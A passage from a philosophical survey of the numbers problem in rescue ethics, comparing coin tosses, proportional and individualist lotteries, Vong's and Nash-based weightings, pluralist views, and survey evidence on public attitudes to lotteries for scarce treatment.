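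Hirose also asks why we should draw the person to save rather than the person to leave behind. Suppose we draw one name to leave behind, and people on the same rock share the same fate. Drawing B or C then condemns both, so A has a two-thirds chance of surviving. Nobody wants this *inverse lottery*, but Hirose sees no principled reason to prefer the usual lottery.

Saunders points out that these objections rely on opposite assumptions, because the inverse lottery pools people's chances of being left behind. He therefore proposes drawing the losers one at a time, without pooling, until we can save everyone who has not been drawn.

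| First loser | Second loser | Who is left | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No draw needed | B and C | 1/3 |
| B | A | C | 1/6 |
| B | C | A | 1/6 |
| C | A | B | 1/6 |
| C | B | A | 1/6 |

A has a one-third chance of survival, and B and C each have a one-half chance. Saunders thinks A has no complaint, because each draw treated everyone still in it alike. But sometimes only B or only C is left, and the boat could carry both. Saunders calls it "fetishistic" to leave the other behind because we drew their name earlier. By the Pareto principle, we should save them too, since this leaves A no worse off. B and C then each have a two-thirds chance and A has one third, as in the proportional lottery.

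Saunders leaves open whether the method always gives proportional chances, but it does when the groups are separate. Suppose we kept drawing until only one name remained. The method stops once everyone left is in the same group, so the last person must also be from that group. Everyone is equally likely to be last, so a group of *k* people out of *n* has a chance of *k*/*n*. Drawing losers one by one therefore gives each group the same chance as spinning Timmermann's wheel, and this equivalence is a good answer to Hirose's inverse lottery.

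Saunders argues against the coin that lowering B's and C's chances would not benefit A. That is true if A's chance stays at one third, but a coin toss would raise it to one half. The Pareto principle doesn't favor either the coin or the weighted lottery, since A has a better chance with the coin, and B and C have a better chance with the lottery. To prefer the weighted lottery, we need a reason to draw between people rather than between rocks.

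Saunders finds one in Scanlon's complaint that the coin ignores C. As Doggett also saw, an additional person often makes no difference to someone who saves the greater number. Scanlon could reply that such a person would have made a difference if the numbers had been different, but a believer in the coin can say the same about C. If we insist that each person make an actual difference, only the weighted lottery will do:

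| People on each rock | Chance of each rock |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% and 50% |
| 2 and 1 | 67% and 33% |
| 3 and 1 | 75% and 25% |
| 3 and 2 | 60% and 40% |

In general, a newcomer raises a group's chance from *k*/*n* to (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1), which is an increase if there is anyone in another group. B and C would prefer certain rescue to a 67 per cent chance, but Saunders replies that wanting it doesn't give them a claim to it.

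A follower of Taurek who denies that one more person must be able to break a tie can also deny that one more person must improve a group's chances. *Spinning the Wheel or Tossing a Coin?* (2011) accepts that the individualist lottery is arguably the best way to let each person make a difference, but still rejects it. It argues that two recent defences of the wheel are implausible if we consider only the non-consequentialist case for them. It concludes that non-consequentialists, if they must choose, should toss a coin rather than spin the wheel. The criticism has some force, because much of the wheel's appeal is that it usually saves the larger group, and a numbers sceptic cannot count that in its favour.

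### Should we share out chances at all?

Hirose has a more basic objection, which also applies to the coin toss. We should distribute what matters, which is being saved, rather than the chance of it. Suppose we have two loaves and two hungry people. If equal chances were enough to show equal concern, we could toss a coin to decide who gets both loaves, but giving each person one is obviously fairer.

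Saunders answers that we can care about both chances and outcomes. Tossing one coin for both loaves guarantees an unequal result, while tossing a separate coin for each loaf gives an equal result half the time. We could also draw names from a hat and exclude the first winner from the second draw, so that each person gets a loaf. All three methods treat the two people alike, but the last has the best result. When we can't divide the good, no method gives everyone an equal share, and we can only share the chances. This reply seems sufficient. The loaves show that a lottery is a poor substitute for equal division, but equal division isn't possible for A, B and C.

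Scanlon objects that we have no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck". Saunders finds this puzzling and suggests Scanlon is assuming that chance has already decided who is in which group. Suppose a ship with five people on board breaks up, leaving four in a lifeboat and David in the water. If each of them was equally likely to be left alone, a proportional lottery would have lowered everyone's chance of rescue from 0.8 to 0.68, just as Timmermann's wheel would have lowered the chances of Batman's hostages.

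But David may be a fisherman who always goes out alone, while the other four only go to sea together. In that case no shuffle has taken place, so he can ask for a lottery that would not be a second one. His position is like that of Taurek's permanent southerners.

Saunders then concedes that, although David may usually be alone at sea, he has no reason to expect to be in the smaller group in a fire or a medicine shortage. If we want one policy for every kind of rescue, it may be unreasonable for him to reject saving the greater number. The case for lotteries would then rest on people who can expect to be in the minority in every kind of rescue, and there may be few of them.

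Scanlon may instead have meant that his tie-breaking argument, if it works, already gives A's claim its full weight, and that a lottery would give A something more. On that reading, the objection depends on the tie-breaking argument.

### Knowing enough to hold the lottery

A captain who sees a crowd at one end of an island and a handful of people at the other knows enough to save the larger group, and he needs to know even less to toss a coin. To hold a proportional lottery, he has to know whether the crowd is ten or fifty times as large as the handful. Doucet argues that this makes weighted lotteries too demanding. If the right act is the one that a correctly weighted lottery selects, a rescuer can act rightly only by holding that lottery, which can require knowledge that is almost impossible to get. Non-consequentialists often complain that consequentialism is too demanding, so it would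 be awkward for them to defend a principle with the same fault.

Timmermann's wheel doesn't avoid the problem. The captain doesn't have to count the people on each side, but he needs a sector for each person, and a full list of names may be harder to get than a rough count.

Consequentialists often reply to this kind of complaint by distinguishing what makes an act right from how we should decide what to do. An act can have the best consequences even if nobody worked them out beforehand. Defenders of the lottery can't easily use this reply, because on their view going to the smaller group is right only if a draw was actually held and that group won.

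They can do better by asking the rescuer to use an estimate. Adams (2020), in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, defines all the rival principles by what the rescuer believes about the size of the groups, because the principles are meant to guide action. If a captain thinks there are 80 people in the north and 20 in the south when there are 75 and 25, the southerners get a 20 per cent chance instead of 25 per cent, a small loss for which nobody could blame the captain. Doucet's objection is stronger when a rescuer has no time to hold any lottery, but most duties lapse when we can't carry them out.

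### More people on the rocks

Adams himself objects that the proportional lottery fails to respect people equally. The problem arises when a rescuer discovers more people after the draw. John sees one person on the first rock and two on the second, and holds a proportional lottery, which the first rock wins. As he swims there, he notices a third person on the second rock, so he holds another lottery, and this time the second rock wins. On the way there, he notices one more person on each rock.

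| People John can see | Chance of each rock | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1/3 and 2/3 | First rock wins |
| 1 and 3 | 1/4 and 3/4 | Second rock wins |
| 2 and 4 | 1/3 and 2/3 | ? |

John's first lottery left out three people, but it happened to use the correct chances, since a third of the six people are on the first rock. Adams thinks that if what matters is giving each group its proportional chance, John must respect the lottery's result and swim back to the first rock. But just before this he was required to go to the second rock, and the only change since then is that one more person has appeared on each rock. If those two people matter equally, their arrival might justify a new lottery, but it can't by itself reverse his duty.

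Adams adds that the individualist lottery avoids this result. Three people had no sector when John first spun the wheel, so he has to spin it again. The two procedures are therefore not practically equivalent, although Timmermann said they were.

The weak step in this argument is the claim that John must go back to the first result. Someone who believes in proportional chances could say that John should hold a new lottery whenever he learns of more people, because he did not consider them in the earlier one. Adams would answer that this makes each person's place in the draw matter, as it does for Timmermann, so it is unclear why a draw between groups would ever be enough. I think Adams is right about that, but this is a reason to prefer the wheel to Kamm's procedure, not to reject weighted lotteries.

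John doesn't even have to ignore the earlier draws. In the case of the sailors who keep falling overboard, Le Blevennec lets the current winner keep a chance of *n*/(*n* + *k*) when *k* people join the first *n*. We can apply this to the rocks if the draws are between people:

- The person on the first rock wins the draw among three people.
- When John sees a fourth person, the winner keeps a 3/4 chance and the newcomer has 1/4. The newcomer wins, so John turns towards the second rock.
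- When he sees two more, the newcomer who won keeps a 4/6 chance and the two latest arrivals have 1/6 each. One of them is on the second rock, which therefore has a 5/6 chance.

Before the first draw, each of the six people has a 1/6 chance of being saved. The original three each have a chance of 1/3 × 3/4 × 4/6, and the fourth has a chance of 1/4 × 4/6. The groups also have their proportional chances overall, and John never has to turn straight back to the other rock when one person arrives on each.

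### People who belong to more than one group

The procedures also differ in overlap cases. In the example from Taurek's first footnote, we can save A alone, A and B, or C alone. Weighting these options by the number of people saved gives them chances of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. One time in four, we would save A and let B die for no reason.

The Pareto principle rules out saving A alone when we could also save B, but each person's chances depend on when we apply it. If we hold the lottery first and save B as well whenever A alone wins, A and B each have a 3/4 chance and C has 1/4. If we remove the option of saving A alone before the lottery, A and B each have 2/3 and C has 1/3. C's chance of living should not depend on whether we list an option that nobody would choose. Hausman (2022) makes this criticism of several lotteries in *Constrained Fairness in Distribution*, using a more complicated example.

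The individualist lottery gives the right answer immediately. If A's or B's sector comes up, we save that person first and then the other, so A and B each have a 2/3 chance of being saved and C has a 1/3 chance.

Removing pointless options turns Taurek's example into an ordinary choice between two separate groups, but in other cases the groups still overlap. Suppose we can save only one of four couples: A and B, A and C, D and E, or D and F. B and C each survive only if their own couple is chosen, while A survives if either couple is. A's chance is therefore the sum of B's and C's, so the three can have equal chances only if those chances are zero. This is a problem for anyone who thinks we must give everyone the highest chance that everyone else can have too, because here that would mean saving nobody.

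Gerard Vong suggests giving each couple a 1/4 chance, so A and D each have a 1/2 chance and everyone else has a 1/4 chance. This seems fair, and as Hausman notes, it makes the lowest chance anyone has as high as possible. We would get the same result from a repeated version of the wheel, in which we spin again among the people we could save along with the winner until we know exactly whom to save.

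### Vong's lottery

In 2020 Vong proposed a general method for overlap cases, which he calls the *exclusive composition-sensitive lottery*. The idea is that each person's share of the chances should go mainly to the groups in which it would help the most other people. The steps are:

1. Give each of the *n* people a share of 1/*n*.
2. If a person belongs to only one group, add their whole share to that group's chance.
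3. If a person belongs to several groups, divide their share between them. Each group's part depends on how many companions the person has there, counting only companions whom the person could be saved without.
4. Draw a group. If a larger group contains everyone in it, draw again among the groups that contain it.

(Hausman's prose puts the condition on companions the other way round, but the worked tables follow it as stated here.)

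Suppose that we can save either Ann, Bill and Chuck, or Chuck and Diane. Each person has a 1/4 share of the chances. Ann's and Bill's shares go to the group of three, and Diane's goes to the pair. Chuck has two companions in one group and one in the other, so he gives two thirds of his share to the three and one third to the pair. The group of three then has a chance of 1/4 × (1 + 1 + 2/3) = 2/3, and the pair has 1/3. Chuck will survive whichever group we save, so his share should not favour either side. It doesn't, because the odds are two to one, as they would be if Ann and Bill were on one rock and Diane were on another. If Chuck had divided his share evenly, the chances would have been 5/8 and 3/8, and Diane would have gained from sharing a rock with him.

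In Taurek's example, Vong's lottery gives A and B a 2/3 chance, as the wheel does. The option of saving A alone includes no one else, so A's whole share goes to the pair.

But Vong's lottery can still be sensitive to pointless options. Suppose we can save either Ann, Bill and Chuck or Chuck and Diane. Hausman adds two options: saving just Ann and Bill, or just Bill and Chuck. Nobody should choose either of these, since we could save all three instead. Yet they change how Bill and Chuck divide their shares, and Diane's chance falls from 1/3 to 5/16. We can prevent this by deleting such options before we start. Hausman objects that this repair doesn't explain why the method went wrong, but the Pareto principle gives a good reason for it, since it rules these options out independently of the lottery. The repeated wheel needs no repair, because if we could save someone with Chuck in a smaller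 group, we could also save them with him in the larger one.

Vong supports his method with a case that involves 1,000 people. We can save people 1 to 500, people 501 to 1,000, or people 2 to 999. If everyone divided their share evenly between their groups, the group of 998 would have slightly less than an even chance. Vong thinks it would be intolerable to be more likely to save 500 people than 998. In his own lottery, person 2 has one companion who counts in the first group (person 1) and 499 who count in the group of 998, so nearly all of person 2's share goes to the larger group. The group of 998 ends up with a chance of about 99.6 per cent. (Hausman gives 96 per cent, which seems to be a slip.)

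That leaves persons 1 and 1,000 with a chance of about 0.2 per cent each. A coin toss between the two groups of 500 would give all 1,000 people a 50 per cent chance, but 500 of them would certainly die. Hausman thinks no formula can balance these considerations in every case. If the good is a life-saving medicine, we should give it to the 998 outright. If it is a seat at a presidential inauguration, equal treatment may matter more than filling 498 more seats.

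Hausman seems right that the answer depends on what we are distributing. But in the numbers problem we already know that the good is life and that everyone has an equal claim to it. His advice to consider the circumstances doesn't help much in deciding whether to save the larger group or hold a lottery when the groups are closer in size.

### How sensitive to numbers must a lottery be?

Vong uses another example to argue that his lottery is better than Timmermann's. There are again 1,000 people, and we can save the first 500, the last 500, or any two people. With the repeated wheel, we draw one person and then a second. If both are in the same half, which happens 499 times out of 999, we save that whole half. Otherwise, we can save only those two. So we are slightly more likely to save two people than 500, which Vong calls "deeply implausible". In his lottery, the chance of saving 500 is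 about 66.7 per cent.

*Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries* (Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka, 2024) changes the example so that we can save any three people instead of any two. The chance that Vong's lottery saves 500 then falls to about 25 per cent. If the wheel is deeply implausible because it will probably save only two people, Vong's lottery should be just as implausible when it will probably save only three.

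They then argue that a lottery need not make saving one of the largest groups more likely than not. Suppose that 1,000 people are in 500 separate pairs and another 500 people are in one group. If everyone's claim has an equal effect on the draw, the group of 500 has a chance of 500/1,500, or one third, and two times in three we save only a pair. We could avoid this only by giving some people's claims more influence than others', but the point of holding a lottery was to treat their claims equally.

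A weaker requirement is that each larger group should have a better chance than each smaller one. Philosophers usually define a weighted lottery this way, but Tank and colleagues show that this requirement fails too. In their example, there are six people, and we can save either any three of the first four or the last two. The last two belong only to their own group, so it has a 2/6 chance. The four possible groups of three differ only in who belongs to them, so they must share the other 4/6 equally. Each group of three therefore has a 1/6 chance, half the pair's chance.

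This is less alarming than it sounds, because we would still save three people two times out of three. It shows that when groups overlap, we learn little by comparing the chances of single groups.

Tank and colleagues propose measuring how sensitive a lottery is to numbers by dividing the expected number of people it saves by the largest number we could save. A score of 1 means we are certain to save as many people as possible.

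| Case with 1,000 people | Individualist lottery | Vong's lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of 500, or any two people | about 0.50 | about 0.67 |
| Two groups of 500, or any three people | 0.2538 | 0.2541 |

They could not construct a case in which the individualist lottery does better than Vong's, so they agree with him that his is more sensitive to numbers. They reject only the claim that the individualist lottery is deeply implausible, because a slight change to the example makes the two lotteries score almost the same.

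This measure is useful for comparing lotteries, but it doesn't determine how high the score should be. Saving one of the largest groups outright always scores 1, so anyone who wants a lottery must accept a lower score for the sake of something else.

In the example with 1,000 people, though, neither lottery gains anything in exchange for its lower score. If we ignored the pairs and tossed a coin between the two halves, we would always save 500 people, and everyone would have a 1/2 chance of survival, compared with about 1/3 in Vong's lottery and about 1/4 with the wheel. If we asked the 1,000 people beforehand, they would all prefer the coin. Vong's criticism of the wheel is therefore sound, but the same example is a strong objection to his own lottery.

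### Choosing weights by bargaining

Another way to set the chances would choose the coin in this example and a proportional lottery between David and the five. Chapman, in *Counting the Numbers Fairly*, suggests that Taurek could learn from the mathematician John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, which is to choose whatever gives the largest product of people's gains over the status quo. Taurek objects to adding up gains across people, and the product does not require us to measure different people's gains on the same scale. Doubling the scale for one person doubles the product for every option, so the ranking stays the same.

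The rule applies to lotteries if we treat each person's chance of rescue as their gain. If the five have a chance of *p*, David has 1 − *p*, and the product for all six people is *p*⁵(1 − *p*). This is largest when *p* is 5/6, which is the proportional lottery. For any two separate groups, the same calculation gives a group of *k* people out of *n* a chance of *k*/*n*. In Taurek's overlap case, the product is *p*²(1 − *p*), so A and B have a 2/3 chance. With groups of 500, 500 and 998, the rule gives the 998 a chance of 99.6 per cent, almost exactly the same as in Vong's lottery.

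Nash's rule gives everyone a chance whenever possible, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. It also never chooses a lottery if another would be better for everyone. So if we can save either of two groups of 500, or just one of any number of pairs drawn from them, the rule gives each group a 1/2 chance and never saves just a pair.

Nash's rule gives proportional weights a rationale that does not depend on pooling people's chances or on letting each new person make a difference. Taurek could still reject it. The larger group does better because each additional person adds another factor to the product. As Chapman explains, Nash showed that his rule is the only one that satisfies a set of conditions including anonymity, the Pareto principle and transitivity. Taurek can accept anonymity and the Pareto principle, but his verdicts about the two rocks conflict with transitivity. The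 rule is more useful to someone who has already decided to give the larger group a better chance and wants to know how much better.

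## How many lives may a lottery cost?

A lottery between two groups of different sizes always saves fewer people on average than going straight to the larger group. Suppose the larger group has *n* people, the smaller has *m*, and the lottery gives the smaller group a chance *p* of being saved. The rescuer then has a chance *p* of saving *n* − *m* fewer people, so the average loss is *p*(*n* − *m*) lives. With a coin, *p* is one half and the loss is (*n* − *m*)/2. With a proportional lottery, *p* is *m*/(*n* + *m*) and the loss is *m*(*n* − *m*)/(*n* + *m*).

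| Sizes of the groups | Lives lost on average with a coin | Lives lost on average with a proportional lottery | Smaller group's chance in the proportional lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 2 | 0.67 | 16.7% |
| 1 and 50 | 24.5 | 0.96 | 2.0% |
| 100 and 101 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 49.8% |
| 100 and 1,000 | 450 | 81.8 | 9.1% |

With one person in the smaller group and *n* in the larger, a proportional lottery saves on average (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) fewer lives than always saving the larger group, a loss of less than one life. The loss can be much greater when both groups are large. For a given number of people at risk, it is greatest when one group is three times the size of the other, at which point it is an eighth of everyone at risk. With 300 people against 100, the lottery saves 50 fewer lives on average, and a coin toss saves 100 fewer.

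The proportional lottery loses fewer lives on average than the coin toss, but only because it gives the smaller group a smaller chance. Giving David a chance of *p* loses an average of 4*p* more lives than saving the five, whichever lottery we use. So if each increase in his chance matters as much as the last, the proportional lottery is never the best choice. Either his chance justifies the loss, and we should raise it to a half, or it doesn't, and we should save the five. Someone who wants to stop at a sixth has to think that the step from no chance to a small one matters more than later increases, as it does under Nash's rule.

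### Fairness as one consideration among others

Broome rejects three procedures that Kamm regards as fair. He thinks that only a coin toss would be fair to David, but that we should save the five without tossing one. A proportional lottery would save more lives on average than a coin toss, but on his view it would not be fair. A coin toss would save two fewer lives on average than going straight to the five, and Broome thinks that is too many to lose for the sake of fairness. It follows from his view that fairness to David is worth less than two lives, but not how much less.

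Parfit reaches the same verdict in a footnote. If we can save either X or Y, a coin toss has some benefit and no downside. If we can save either X's life or Y's arm, a toss would still have the benefit of giving Y a chance, but X would die if Y won. Parfit thinks the case for the toss is outweighed there, and also in the case of David and the five. He grants that David's position is "in a way" unfair, but calls this a natural injustice, which a coin can only transfer to other people: "Making more depend on luck will not abolish bad luck."

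That is a good answer to anyone who hopes the coin will cancel David's misfortune. It is a weaker answer to Broome, who is concerned with how the rescuer treats David compared with the others. Parfit doesn't need it, since he has already granted that the coin has some merit.

### Why some choices are harder than others

If giving everyone a chance and saving more lives both matter, the balance between them should change with the size of the groups. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, starts by observing that choosing between saving one person and saving two feels like a dilemma, while choosing between one and a million does not. Taurek can't explain the difference, because he would toss a coin in both cases. Neither can someone who always saves the larger group, because on that view the answer should be equally obvious in both.

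Lawlor then compares one against two with 1,000,000 against 1,000,001. In each case, a coin toss saves half a life fewer on average than saving the larger group. In the first case, the toss gives a chance to one person who would otherwise have none, and in the second it gives a chance to a million. Lawlor concludes that the value of equal chances may outweigh the additional life in the second case, even if we should save the two in the first.

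This explanation adds up the chances of a million people, so a numbers sceptic can't use it. Lawlor accepts that numbers count and thinks Taurek was right only about the value of giving people a chance.

Lawlor is doubtful about weighted lotteries. If we held one between one person and a million, and the one person won, we would have to let the million die. He thinks we should have prevented this by saving the million at the start, but he admits that he has little to say to anyone who doesn't share this intuition. The average losses given above suggest a better argument. The lottery loses almost one more life on average than saving the million would, and it gives the lone person a chance of about one in a million. The coin toss that Lawlor favours between the two huge groups loses an average of half a life and gives a million people an even chance.

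Lawlor extends the view to rescues that may fail. Suppose we can try to save either Smith or Jones. If the chance of success is 19.9 per cent for Smith and 20 per cent for Jones, tossing a coin instead of choosing Jones barely lowers the expected number of lives saved. If the chances are 0.01 and 99.99 per cent, tossing a coin lowers it by about half a life and gives Smith only a 0.005 per cent chance of survival. He thinks we might see a dilemma in the first case but not in the second.

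A referee wondered whether equal chances would require a rescuer with better odds of saving Jones to tie bricks to his own feet before swimming out. Lawlor replies that Taurek was answering a question about a different situation. A simpler reply would appeal to the Pareto principle, since leaving the bricks behind is better for Jones and worse for nobody.

Lang and Lawlor later named this position *pluralism*. In their main example, meteorites are about to destroy two islands, and a third country, Gamma, can shoot down only one of them. Gamma's president is about to toss a coin when a researcher reports that one island has 100,000,002 people and the other 100,000,001. Lang and Lawlor think it would be absurd to let a difference of one person decide which island to save. But they also think it would be absurd to toss a coin if the choice were between the first island and Tom, a man alone in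 the Pacific.

A defender of the coin toss might make an exception for catastrophes. Lang and Lawlor reply that this is already a form of pluralism, and that the exception is hard to state. If it doesn't apply when both outcomes are catastrophic, we should toss a coin between saving 100,000 people and saving 100 billion.

The view that we should always save the larger group also faces an objection. Suppose a lifeboat is overloaded and the same number of people must die whoever is chosen. If only the number of survivors matters, nobody could object to a policy of sacrificing the Irish passengers first. Most of us would object, and would want some kind of lottery. Anyone who agrees that chances matter in the lifeboat has to explain why chances should never affect the choice between two islands.

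One explanation is that holding a lottery in the lifeboat causes no extra deaths. Someone could think that fairness matters only as a tie-breaker between options that save equally many people, and still condemn the policy on Irish passengers. So the lifeboat example doesn't refute the view that we should save the greater number. The example of the two islands is a stronger objection, though the president may be reluctant partly because no real census is accurate to one person.

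### Mixing the two without adding people up

Martin Peterson's *The Mixed Solution to the Number Problem* (2009) argues that fairness and the number of people saved both count, and that we can defend this without comparing how much different people gain. He meant this argument to be acceptable to critics of aggregation. His book *The Dimensions of Consequentialism* (2013) sets out a wider theory, in which several aspects of an act, such as wellbeing and equality, determine how right it is. On this view, an act that is best in one respect but not in another is somewhat right and somewhat wrong.

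Gertken, in *Mixed Feelings About Mixed Solutions*, objects that Peterson can't explain why a lottery is entirely wrong when the difference in numbers is very large. If rightness comes in degrees, a coin toss between saving one person and saving a million would still be somewhat right, because it is the best option for equal chances. Gertken also thinks that Peterson relies on implausible assumptions about what is good for an individual. Gertken's own mixed solution allows aggregation but bases it on reasons, in the hope of avoiding the usual objections. Gertken leaves open whether any mixed solution is fully satisfactory.

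Peterson advises someone facing such a choice to pick at random, giving each act a probability that reflects how right it is. In a rescue, this seems to mean drawing lots to decide whether to draw lots. Ralf Bader, reviewing the book, objects that choosing at random between a better option and a slightly worse one brings a chance of loss and no chance of gain. Lang and Lawlor avoid this objection because they expect the rescuer to judge which value matters more in the case at hand and act on that judgement.

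### Benefits too small to count

Kamm asks which benefits are too small to justify taking away someone's chance. She would not choose between Fred and George on the basis of Helga's finger. Likewise, she would toss a coin to decide whether to save one person or to save another and also cure a third person's sore throat. In *Are There Irrelevant Utilities?*, Kamm (1998) distinguishes additional benefits to the people whose lives are at stake from benefits to others, and argues that we should sometimes disregard the lesser good and sometimes not.

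That leaves Doggett's question of how large a loss must be before it counts. Bourguignon and Mossé, in *How to Count Sore Throats*, develop an answer Kamm suggested. If the sore throat decides whom we save, one of the two people facing death loses the half chance of living that a coin toss would have given them. So an additional benefit can break a tie between two lives only if it is of a kind that could compete with a half chance of life.

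The test explains one of Kamm's more puzzling judgements. Kamm thinks we should save a life rather than prevent any number of people from losing the use of one leg, but also that one person's leg can break a tie between two lives. On this account, losing the use of a leg is too small a harm to weigh against a life but large enough to weigh against a half chance of life. Bourguignon and Mossé don't argue that Kamm is right about sore throats, and someone who thinks enough sore throats could outweigh a half chance of life can use the same test to disagree with her.

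The answer is less clear when there are more than two options. If we can save only one of a vast number of people, a fair lottery gives each of them a tiny chance. Perhaps we may then let a sore throat decide who lives, because nobody loses much of a chance. But any fair chance of life might keep significant weight, however small it is. Letting the sore throat decide would then be worse, since it would deprive so many people of their chances. Bourguignon and Mossé don't choose between these views. The first suits people who judge risks *ex ante*, by the chances beforehand, and the second suits people who judge them *ex post*, by the outcome, since whoever would have won still loses their life.

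### A hundred against a hundred and one

These views give different answers when we can save either 100 people or 101 others. On Bourguignon and Mossé's test, the additional person's life can compete with a half chance of life, so it breaks the tie, just as it would with one person against two. The test compares the additional person's claim with the largest chance that any one person would lose. Lawlor instead compares it with all hundred lost chances together.

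Pummer (2023) thinks it is permissible to save the 100, even though there is more reason overall to save the 101. He distinguishes *requiring reasons*, which tend to make an act obligatory, from *permitting reasons*, which can make it permissible to do something else. The requiring reasons favour the 101, but we also have a permitting reason to save each of the 100. He thinks these permitting reasons are together strong enough to make saving the 100 permissible.

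| View | 100 against 101 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the greater number | Save the 101 | One more person lives |
| Bourguignon and Mossé's test | Save the 101 | A life can compete with a half chance of life |
| Lang and Lawlor | Probably toss a coin | The chances of 100 people against half a life |
| Broome | Toss a coin if fairness is worth half a life | Fairness weighed against expected deaths |
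| Pummer | Save either group | The permitting reasons add up |

The Gini argument also supports tossing a coin here. *Imprecision in the ethics of rescue* (2023) agrees with Pummer that the answer depends on how large the groups are, but for a different reason. It argues that the deaths of different people are on a par, so a small difference in numbers need not make one outcome worse.

Pummer's permission to save the 100 is the more surprising verdict if we care about chances. A rescuer who goes straight to the 100 is certain to save one fewer person than she could have, twice the average loss from a coin toss, and gives the other 101 no chance. Lang and Lawlor would accept a loss of life in return for fairness, but this rescuer gains no fairness. Pummer can answer that he is describing what a rescuer may do, not what would be best.

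### Is there an exchange rate?

None of these writers says how many lives a fair chance is worth, but their verdicts imply some limits. If we should save two people rather than one, the one person's half chance of being saved is worth less than half a life, because tossing a coin would save half a life fewer on average. If we should toss a coin between 100 and 101 people, the average loss is again half a life, but the coin gives 100 people a half chance, so each of those chances is worth more than a two-hundredth of a life.

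Someone who agrees with Lawlor about both easy cases still doesn't know what to do when the choice is between 100 people and 150. Tossing a coin would save 25 fewer lives on average than saving the larger group, and giving the 100 a chance could be worth anything from half a life to 50 lives.

We also can't pick a rate within these limits and apply it everywhere. If 100 people's chances are worth more than half a life, then at a fixed rate 100 million people's chances are worth more than 500,000 lives. We would have to toss a coin between saving 100 million people and saving 101 million, though on average half a million more people would die than if we saved the larger group. Pummer faces the same problem if his permitting reasons add up at a fixed rate, since we would then be allowed to save the smaller group without a coin toss and let a million more people die.

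A pluralist can avoid this by saying that the value of chances grows more slowly than the number of people who get them. Lawlor's explanation requires a million people's chances to matter more than one person's, but they need not matter a million times more. That seems the right reply, but it replaces one unknown number with an unknown function relating the number of people to the value of their chances.

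Bader's more general worry about Peterson's theory is that if two aspects of an act are truly irreducible, we can't trade one off against the other. Peterson makes them comparable by measuring each on a scale from 0 to 1, but then it is hard to see why we can't combine them into a single value. The theory's results also depend heavily on the choice of scale. If 0 stands for the worst available option and 1 for the best, then saving 100 people instead of 101 gets the same score for lives, 0, as saving one person instead of a million.

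This is less damaging to Lang and Lawlor, who call their two values irreducible but don't try to measure them. Even without a scale for promises, we can judge that keeping a trivial promise matters less than saving a life. Lang and Lawlor follow the philosopher W. D. Ross in thinking that we are often surer of our general principles than of what to do in a particular case, and they leave the weights of the two values for later work. They add that their rivals' definite answers are a virtue only if they are correct.

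The lack of a rate doesn't refute pluralism, but it limits how much pluralism can guide a rescuer. Pluralism rules out tossing a coin between Tom and an island of 100 million, and it makes a toss reasonable between two nearly equal populations. In between, two conscientious rescuers could weigh the same values and act differently. That may be tolerable for a lone swimmer, but a rescue service needs a written policy.

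The service could ask the people it serves how much safety they would give up for a fair draw. Someone equally likely to be any of the 201 people has a 50.25 per cent chance of rescue if the service always goes to the larger group, and 50 per cent if it tosses a coin. The coin lowers each person's chance by a quarter of a percentage point. With one person against five, it lowers it by 33 points. People who care only about surviving, like Bradley's hostages, would accept neither reduction, while others might accept the first but probably not the second. Their answers would show how much safety people are willing to give up, but only if they don't know which group they will be in, unlike Taurek's permanent southerners.

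## What do people choose, and where have lotteries been used?

If a rescue service asked people how much safety they would give up for a fair draw, their answer might well be very little. In most surveys, the public likes lotteries less than other ways of allocating scarce treatment. But these surveys usually describe cases in which the same number of people benefit whoever wins, so they give only indirect evidence about Taurek's coin toss between groups of different sizes.

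### A lottery or a committee

In *Lottery or Triage?* (2025), Thomas, Roope and colleagues surveyed 15,380 people in 14 countries between November 2020 and May 2021, when COVID-19 vaccines were new and scarce. Everyone read about a clinic with 1,000 nurses and only 500 doses. Half read that the clinic would draw 500 names from a container. The other half read that independent physicians, who knew none of the nurses, would study their medical histories and choose the 500 who would benefit most. Each person then rated their agreement that the method was appropriate, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree).

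| Country | Lottery | Expert committee |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 21.1 | 51.3 |
| France | 22.2 | 54.0 |
| Spain | 28.9 | 61.1 |
| United Kingdom | 34.5 | 65.8 |
| United States | 49.6 | 63.6 |
| China | 60.5 | 69.5 |
| India | 62.3 | 69.8 |
| All 14 countries | 37.3 | 61.2 |

The committee scored higher in every country, although the gap in India was small enough to be due to chance. In most countries the most common score for the lottery was zero. People on the political right gave the lottery 50 on average, and people on the left gave it 28. Thomas and colleagues write that people with higher incomes liked the lottery more, but they report average scores of 36 for people with high incomes and 43 for people with low incomes.

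These scores measure agreement, so an average of 37 does not mean that 37 per cent of people would choose a lottery. The study also does not compare two ways of breaking a tie. The committee picks the nurses who will benefit most, so it promises a better result as well as a reasoned decision, and Thomas and colleagues accept that their description may have overstated how well the physicians would do this. Someone could agree with Fumagalli that claims are rarely equal, score the lottery low for that reason, and still want a draw between nurses whose claims were equal.

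Earlier experiments with Dutch students, the model for Thomas and colleagues' study, come closer to a tie. In one scenario, two patients will die without treatment and the hospital has one bed. Only 36 per cent of the students thought a coin toss would be fair. Most said the two patients were equally deserving, yet only 17 per cent chose to toss a coin instead of picking one of them. Henning thinks a rescuer may pick in this way. But some students may have picked because they noticed a difference they did not want to admit, and a lottery is meant to keep such differences out of the decision.

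Thomas and colleagues also review other surveys. When 515 people ranked eight principles for allocating scarce resources, they put saving the most lives and treating the sickest first at the top, and lotteries last. Random selection had the least support in a Korean survey, and people in a Portuguese survey considered lotteries the least fair method. Opinion was more divided in a study of ventilator allocation in more than twenty countries. Many people wanted hospitals to use every available medical criterion, while many others wanted them to use none and rely on a lottery or first come, first served.

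The high ranking of "saving the most lives" is only weak evidence against Taurek's view, because people were ranking general principles. Someone could rank that principle first and still want a coin toss to decide between saving 100 people and saving 101.

### What people will give up for a coin toss

Kneer and Viehoff (2023), in *Are there Irrelevant Utilities?*, asked lay people about the kind of case that led Kamm to say that curing someone's sore throat should not decide who lives. Some preferred equal chances to a better outcome, and more did so when the difference in outcomes was small.

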